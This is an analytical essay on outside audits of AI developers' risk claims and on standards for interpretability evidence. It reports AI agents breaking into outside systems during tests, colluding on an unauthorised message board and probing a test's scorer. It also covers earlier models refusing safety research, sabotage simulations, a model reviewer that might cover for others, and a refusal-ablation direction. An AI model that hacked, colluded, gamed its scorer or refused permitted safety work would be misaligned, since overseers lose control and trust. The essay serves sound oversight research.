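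An absence of known incidents can also mislead. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, in some cases as far back as April. These models came after Opus 4.6, so the disclosure doesn't refute METR's verdict on that model, but it shows that incidents can go unreported for months. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, dates and types of test its review of 141,006 runs covered, and asked whether the company could now affirm that there had been only three incidents.

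### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk rating stayed at "very low" through the spring and early summer, though in April the company added that the risk was higher for Claude Mythos Preview than for previous models. It raised the rating to "low" in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic believed that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but was less certain because of the recent incidents.

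A rating can reasonably change even when no step of the company's argument has changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent if the argument is sound and 5 per cent if it has a serious gap. If the probability of a gap is 2 per cent, the overall risk is about 0.2 per cent. If the incidents raise that probability to 20 per cent, the overall risk is about 1.1 per cent, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument has missed something. Outside review is therefore valuable even when a report is well argued.

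The August report describes such a gap, though it concerns biological weapons and not misalignment. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with such weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of flagged traffic. Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts, then read the most suspicious ones and found no clearly concerning misuse. But its February report did not cover these platforms, so a reviewer who checked every sentence of it would still have missed the problem. Anthropic has now changed that report's verdict from "very low" to "low".

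Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, keeps the misalignment rating at "low" and refers readers to the August report for the argument. That report covers the period to 15 July and concentrates on two other models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The rating for Opus 5.5 therefore depends on the model being similar enough to its predecessors, and on Anthropic's own tests of it. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. The scores come from simulated scenarios, which the model may recognise as tests.

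METR had objected to a similar inference in March. It thought the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were large enough that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. It wanted to see experiments in which changes of that size had left a model's alignment intact. The same request would be reasonable for Opus 5.5.

METR tested Opus 5.5 before its release but examined a different claim. METR (2026) had access through a programming interface for ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It explicitly did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's announcement names METR as an external evaluator and, in the next sentence, describes the results of the company's own alignment audit, so readers could easily conclude that METR had confirmed those results.

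Published outside scrutiny of this claim was therefore more thorough for Opus 4, a much weaker model, than for Opus 5.5. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can now demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not done so.

### What each kind of access can test

Stephen Casper and colleagues gave the first full account of how access limits an audit in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets her examine the weights and activations and retrain the model, which makes it easier to find failures and bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. They added a third kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. They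 argued that developers could grant auditors most of this access without handing over the weights, for instance by having them work at a secure site.

| Access | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product answers chosen prompts | What the model does without its safeguards |
| Unreleased model with raw reasoning | Abilities, and conduct in staged scenarios | Whether the model took the scenarios to be real |
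| Activations and weights | Whether a supposed internal feature affects behaviour, and what retraining brings out | What the developer rewarded in training |
| Training records | What the developer rewarded | What the model learned from it |
| Logs of tests and internal use | What the model did, and in what order | Its reasons, and anything nobody logged |
| Staff | Whether the company's account matches what its employees know | What nobody at the company knows |

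Reviewers now regularly get more access than the public interface provides. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four Anthropic models, including an unreleased snapshot, in simulations where the model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and could sabotage safety research. Such tests can find problems that the developer has overlooked or thought unimportant. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier models had refused to help with safety research especially often in UK AISI's tests.

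Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 drew partly on interpretability, but METR's evidence for both sabotage reviews consisted of documents, answers to questions and behavioural tests. METR therefore could not repeat experiments on the model's activations or weights. An outsider who reads that steering along some direction barely changed a model's behaviour still has to trust the company about the direction, the strength of the steering and the experiments it left out.

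Reviewers have mostly received summaries of training records. Anthropic used a model to scan Opus 4.6's training environments for anything that rewarded seeking power, and told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of them. Staff had done a basic manual check that those were no more worrying than the others. This reassured METR enough to downgrade its objection, but METR was relying on Anthropic's description of both checks. It recommended using several different models for such scans, since a single model might miss the same thing every time or, in the worst case, cover for another model.

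In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated the attack in August and established from logs that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. A reviewer could not have learned any of this from the test score or by questioning a single copy of the model.

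METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. This conclusion is less certain than the number of messages because it relies on the agents' written reasoning to infer their motives. Logs help only if somebody reads them in time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

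### Who can answer for a claim

Scientists often rely on results they can't check themselves. Inkeri Koskinen, in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024), examines the view that this is justified because some person or group answers for each result and colleagues can hold them to account for carelessness. She argues that opaque AI tools undermine this justification, because a tool can't be accountable and the scientists who use it don't understand it well enough to vouch for it.

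Uwe Peters replied that human experts' minds are opaque too. A doctor may reach a correct diagnosis without being able to fully explain how, and patients can still reasonably trust her and hold her responsible. Peters also argued that people can take responsibility for a system without completely understanding it, and that requiring complete understanding would give developers an excuse when their products fail.

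Peters is right that Anthropic can be held responsible for a miscounted survey or a filter that was switched off without understanding how its network works. But his comparison with human experts leaves out much of why it is reasonable to trust them. People have long experience of how other people make mistakes and deceive, and a doctor who deceives her patients can lose her licence. Neither safeguard applies to a model, so the company has to be held accountable instead.

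A company can be held to account only for mistakes that someone can discover. METR found the miscounted survey response because it could compare the summary with the results. No comparable record exists for the claim that a model has no hidden goals, so an error in that claim might be discovered only after it had done harm. Nobody has a track record of predicting whether AI models will cause catastrophes, so reviewers also lack the evidence of past accuracy that a reliabilist might accept instead.

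Anthropic also had an AI model, Mythos 5, review a draft of the August report, although a model can't be held accountable for its review. According to The Next Web, the company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. After 24 minutes, the model called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as more reassuring than the record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

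These criticisms deserve some weight, because Anthropic had the same records and conceded the points against its interest. The favourable overall verdict deserves much less weight, because the reviewer was assessing whether Claude models might have hidden aims, and if they did, the reviewer would probably have them too.

### Who decides what readers see

METR publishes its reviews on terms agreed with developers. Anthropic did not pay METR for testing Opus 5.5, which removes one obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also needs developers to keep granting it access, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. But it has called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, which suggests that this has not stopped it from criticizing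 them.

Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's Opus 4.6 review. It didn't use the veto, and METR reports rewording only one minor point, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. But even an unused veto weakens a favourable review, because readers can't tell whether they would have seen an unfavourable one. Anthropic partly addressed this by letting METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove only confidential information.

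A less obvious kind of selection occurs when the developer revises its report during the review. METR's draft review of the pilot report listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists three and nine. Anthropic had fixed many of the faults, as a review is meant to encourage, but readers of the final text can't see how good the company's unaided work was. In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews, one of the report as first submitted and one of the revision. METR (2026) recommends reading the first, which is the better guide to how far to trust a risk report that no outsider has reviewed.

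METR saw all five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report and judged that they had little influence on its conclusions. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published other information it had shared with METR privately. Some of that information is relevant to the evidence, such as flaws in an experiment on whether the model could complete a harmful side task unnoticed.

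### Embedded evaluators and required audits

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI development. His first proposal was that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what other companies did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later, METR was still working under the older arrangement of temporary access through an interface.

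By November, METR was publishing estimates of what was happening inside Anthropic. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports METR's finding that AI was speeding up AI research there by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In its September system card, Anthropic had said that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling. thezvi argues that the company can no longer be confident of staying below that level. METR's figure is for a newer internal model than the one Anthropic was releasing, so it doesn't directly contradict the company's claim. But the range runs from just below a doubling to well above it, which is a poor basis for confidence, and readers would not have known this from Anthropic's rating alone.

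An estimate of this kind is a step towards what Amodei proposed, but it doesn't by itself fulfil the pledge. An embedded evaluator could, for example, interview more than one employee or check an answer against the training records, neither of which METR managed in 2025. The evaluator would need the right to look at things the company had not thought to offer. Someone with that right might have found the contractor platforms. Unless the evaluator also had the right to publish, the findings would help the company more than the public.

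Illinois's audit requirement means that the developers it covers can't choose to go without an outside check. The auditor's access will determine whether the audit tests a claim about misalignment. An auditor who receives only the company's documents and written answers can establish that a risk report matches them, but would still have to trust the company that they are complete.

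## Proposed standards for accepting a claim

Complete access to a model doesn't settle every dispute about what it is doing. In 2023 and 2024, two teams published explanations of how small networks solve the same algorithmic task. Both teams had all the weights and both papers seemed credible, but the mechanisms they proposed contradicted each other. A third team later found that both explanations were partly right, and that they were hard to compare because the experiments had used different methods. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) both start from this case and propose better standards. Several more proposals have followed, and the field has not settled on any of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey, describes the field's standards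 as still evolving and adds its own evaluation framework.

### Choosing between explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi first ask whether an explanation is of the right kind. It has to be about the network itself, refer to things that are really in it, make testable predictions, and give a step-by-step causal chain leading to the behaviour. Among explanations that qualify, they prefer those with more "explanatory virtues", properties that they take to be signs of truth. They collect about a dozen from philosophers of science and consider three the most important for choosing between explanations:

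- **Simplicity** can mean positing few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short program.
- **Fruitfulness** is success in predicting data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed.
- **Being hard to vary** means that no small edit would improve the balance between fit and complexity.

They define the last of these with a score,

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. E is hard to vary if every small edit lowers the score. Suppose a rule for when a model refuses takes 20 bits to state and has a log probability of −40 bits, so it scores −60. Adding an exception for requests written as poems costs 12 bits. If the exception improves the fit by 5 bits, the score falls to −67 and the original rule stands. If it improves the fit by 30 bits, the score rises to −42, so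 the original rule was too easy to improve.

The result depends on how one measures complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an open question for interpretability. In the coloured-shapes example from the discussion of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), counting active units favours the SAE with nine combined units, because it uses one unit per coloured shape while the SAE with six uses two. Counting bits favours the SAE with six, because its list of directions is shorter and the codes are equally long. Naming one combination out of nine takes about 3.17 bits, and so does naming one colour out of three and one shape out of three.

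Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most promising method is the compact proof. A researcher turns her explanation of a network into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for it. The program could always do this by trying every input, but that takes far too long for a large network. A correct explanation lets the program skip most cases and still prove a high minimum, while a wrong one leads to a weak guarantee or a long proof. Wilson Wu and colleagues, who reconciled the two rival explanations, used this method. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees from it for much larger models, so it can't settle disputes about chatbots.

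### Saying what the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues propose a checklist for reporting results. Researchers write down what they measured, which rung of Pearl's causal ladder their method reaches, and which rung their wording requires. If the wording requires a higher rung than the method reaches, they can run another experiment or weaken the wording. They also list the alternative explanations they haven't ruled out and the models and tasks to which the claim applies.

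Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. Of the 185 they could score, 99 (53.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 44 to 63 per cent) used words that could be read as claiming more than the method supports. Most of these were one rung too strong, typically calling a patching result "the circuit". Another 23 were two rungs too strong, such as those presenting a probing result as what the model "encodes". The rate was about the same inside and outside abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

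These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding under human oversight. When Joshi and colleagues gave seven models the same claims and fixed instructions, the rate ranged from 34 to 66 per cent, and Opus 4.5's own rate fell to 41.9 per cent. The models' agreement on the strength of the wording fell below the threshold the team had set in advance. The sample was not stratified, and the team hasn't published the list of papers. The team also scored "may encode" the same as "encodes" because it judged that readers tend to miss such qualifications. Excusing the claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase lowers the rate to 47 per cent. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers might interpret the wording and did not find the results themselves unreliable.

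Wording is hard to standardise, even within one set of materials. The survey's instructions put "encodes" on the highest rung, but the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. An author could therefore pass the checklist with a sentence that would count as two rungs too strong under the survey's instructions.

Lin and Liu also want authors to state their assumptions, as economists do. An economist who claims that an extra year of school raises wages has to explain why the difference in wages isn't just due to abler pupils staying in school longer. Under Lin and Liu's protocol, an interpretability paper would state in the abstract whether its claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. A numbered section would list the assumptions and give, for each one, a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what would count against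 it. The paper would also discuss how its conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false. Lin and Liu object that researchers report a high score, such as one for faithfulness, when they should explain why that score would single out the proposed mechanism.

An audit of ten papers found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them, though six discussed the assumptions in part. The auditors chose the ten deliberately, and one person did the coding, so the result can't be used to estimate how common such sections are. A second audit found none in 30 papers, but it adds almost no evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and such a section would be in the main text. The two coders also agreed about disclosure for only 57 per cent of the papers.

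The first audit seems harsh in at least one case. Lin and Liu recorded Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect-object circuit as having no test that could have counted against its claim. But the paper's completeness test could have, and it did when a greedy search chose the heads to remove. The audits support the modest conclusion that authors rarely put their assumptions under a heading where readers could find them.

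### New data and later criticism

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could be used to evaluate models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. To show why claims should be predictive, it uses the example of a translation model that has to choose a gender for "doctor" in Spanish. Suppose that in the model's training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which wouldn't. Both readings fit the data equally well, however often a researcher repeats the experiment. But they predict different results for sentences about female doctors, so the researcher has to test such sentences to find out which reading is right.

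Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods and found that none met all three standards. Probes passed on reproducibility and SAEs failed. One problem is that "reproducible" covers both finding the same mechanism on another run and having the interpretation hold for different inputs. Probes do better on the first than the second, since they often fail on new kinds of text. A rating for a whole method is also too coarse for judging a single claim, since some SAE features are far more stable than others.

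Hu and colleagues don't rate methods. They set out the questions that separate an experimental result from a mechanism, starting with how far the result depends on the measurement, as the indirect-object circuit's faithfulness did on the choice of ablation. Their five further principles tell researchers to:

1. treat the choice of object, such as a neuron, direction or circuit, as a hypothesis;
2. separate information that is present from information that the model uses;
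3. separate showing that a part matters from showing what it does;
4. find out how the parts depend on each other;
5. look for what stays the same in other conditions or other models, and reconsider the choice of object.

An experiment on mice shows why the fourth question needs its own evidence. Before a planned movement, neurons are active in matching areas on both sides of the brain. When researchers briefly silenced one side, this disturbed the activity, but it soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Each side can evidently restore the other, which silencing only one would not have shown. Hu and colleagues don't say when a researcher has done enough. A study may deal with a few of the questions and leave the rest to others.

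Readers of a claim should be able to find later work that tests it. Researchers have retested the indirect-object circuit for four years, but someone who opens the 2022 paper sees none of their results. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, failed experiments and criticism, with guidelines that anyone can challenge. Software would record which claims depend on which assumptions and warn readers when an assumption turned out to be false. Biology and medicine have agreed standards for reporting experiments or grading evidence, which suggests that the guidelines are feasible. Whether the platform would work is less certain, because it needs many active users, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge they haven't recruited any yet.

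### "This direction controls refusal"

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that, in a range of open chat models, removing a single direction from the activations mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A developer might get both results on its own model and write that "this direction controls refusal".

| Proposal | Judgement of the sentence | What would improve it |
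|---|---|---|
| Explanatory virtues | Simple and testable, but not yet a mechanistic explanation | The steps from prompt to refusal |
| Matching words to evidence | One rung too strong | "Adding this direction increased refusals on our test prompts" |
| Disclosing assumptions | Incomplete | A list of assumptions, such as that the change activates no other pathway, with tests |
| Falsifiable, reproducible, predictive | Falsifiable, with the rest untested | Repeated runs, and correct predictions for new kinds of prompt |
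| Principles of Hu and colleagues | Shows that the direction matters, not what it does | An experiment that separates its possible roles |
| Continuous review | Provisional | Replication and criticism by outsiders |

The proposals disagree most about whether better wording is enough. In Joshi and colleagues' survey, "controls" is one rung too strong for a steering experiment but "mediates" is acceptable, so the developer could fix the sentence by changing one word. Hu and colleagues would still want to know what the direction does, which rewording can't show. It might represent that a request is harmful, the decision to decline, or just an apologetic tone. If it represents harm, adding it to a harmless request should also make the model call the request harmful when asked.

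They also differ about how much weight to give simplicity. A single direction is a simpler explanation than several, which counts in its favour. But Joshi and colleagues warn that when a concept is spread over several directions, a method that looks for the single best one will find only part of the concept, and may find a different part with different data. The developer should therefore search for other directions that affect refusal before treating simplicity as evidence.

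A failure on new data can also lead to different verdicts. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Connor Kissane and colleagues in which a refusal feature found with chat data did not carry over to SAEs trained on web text. Lee and colleagues treat this as a reason to distrust the feature. Under the wording standard, the developer could keep the claim and restrict it to chats. That would be reasonable for a simple chatbot but risky for an agent that reads web pages.

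The developer can publish the weaker sentence now. The table isn't enough to decide whether the developer should rely on the direction in a product, because none of its judgements depends on the consequences of a mistake.

### How the cost of error sets the standard

Inductive risk is the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

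Rudner argued that scientists who report a probability and let others decide what to do still accept a claim on incomplete evidence when they settle on that probability. In 2000 Heather Douglas showed that the problem also arises earlier, for example when pathologists classify borderline tumours in rats exposed to dioxin. A researcher studying refusal faces the same kind of choice when she decides whether an evasive answer counts as a refusal. Sullivan applied the idea to opaque models by comparing the melanoma and sexual-orientation networks.

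A short calculation makes the point precise. Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Relying on it gains B if it is true and costs L if it is false, while not relying on it gains and costs nothing. The expected gain from relying on it is pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if

p > L/(L + B)

If L and B are equal, the developer should rely on the claim when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be true. L and B might be equal when the developer only uses the direction to choose the next experiment, and the worst outcome is a wasted week. If the developer wants to drop another safeguard because of the claim, L might be 99 times B, which would raise the threshold to 99 per cent.

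The threshold also determines how much testing is needed. Suppose the claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true before testing, and would pass a test 95 per cent of the time if true and 20 per cent of the time if false. Each independent pass multiplies the odds by 95/20 = 4.75. One pass raises the probability to 83 per cent, two to 96 per cent and three to just over 99 per cent. Repeating the test on the same kind of prompt would add less.

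Lowering L can be easier than raising p. If the developer keeps a second monitor that prevents nine-tenths of the expected loss, L falls from 99B to 9.9B and the threshold falls from 99 to about 91 per cent. The probability p must be for the claim the developer relies on. To drop a safeguard, the developer needs to be confident that the direction will still work on jailbreaks that users haven't written yet, which is much less likely to be true than the claim about its test prompts.

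### Objections to fixed standards

Some researchers worry that formal rules would slow exploration or come too early for such a young field. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and easy to revise, and Lin and Liu would apply theirs only to papers that make causal claims. The threshold calculation supports them, since a claim used only to suggest experiments needs little evidence. A more serious worry is that authors would copy standard paragraphs of assumptions without thinking about them. Lin and Liu propose telling reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from boilerplate, but this would help only if reviewers had the time and knowledge to do it.

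Another objection is that the virtues conflict. A more accurate explanation is often less simple, and a circuit can't always be faithful, complete and minimal at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest discarding an explanation if another is at least as good on every virtue and better on at least one. This can still leave several explanations. Wang and colleagues' 13-head circuit was simpler than their 26-head circuit but less complete, so neither would be discarded. The choice between them depends on whether someone wants a short description or every component that could produce the behaviour.

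It may also be impossible to identify a model's internal variables completely, but Joshi and colleagues argue that few uses require it. They suggest that a classifier that separates two groups with a straight boundary works equally well under any invertible linear mixing of the variables. Steering requires the right group of directions, and editing a single fact requires the individual variables. In the speech-and-music example, the blended code would therefore be good enough for such a classifier but not for switching off the music alone. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum identification each task needs in practice is still an open question. If they are right about steering, the developer has to show that the directions it changes don't also carry something else the model needs, but it doesn't have to prove that its refusal direction is the only correct one.
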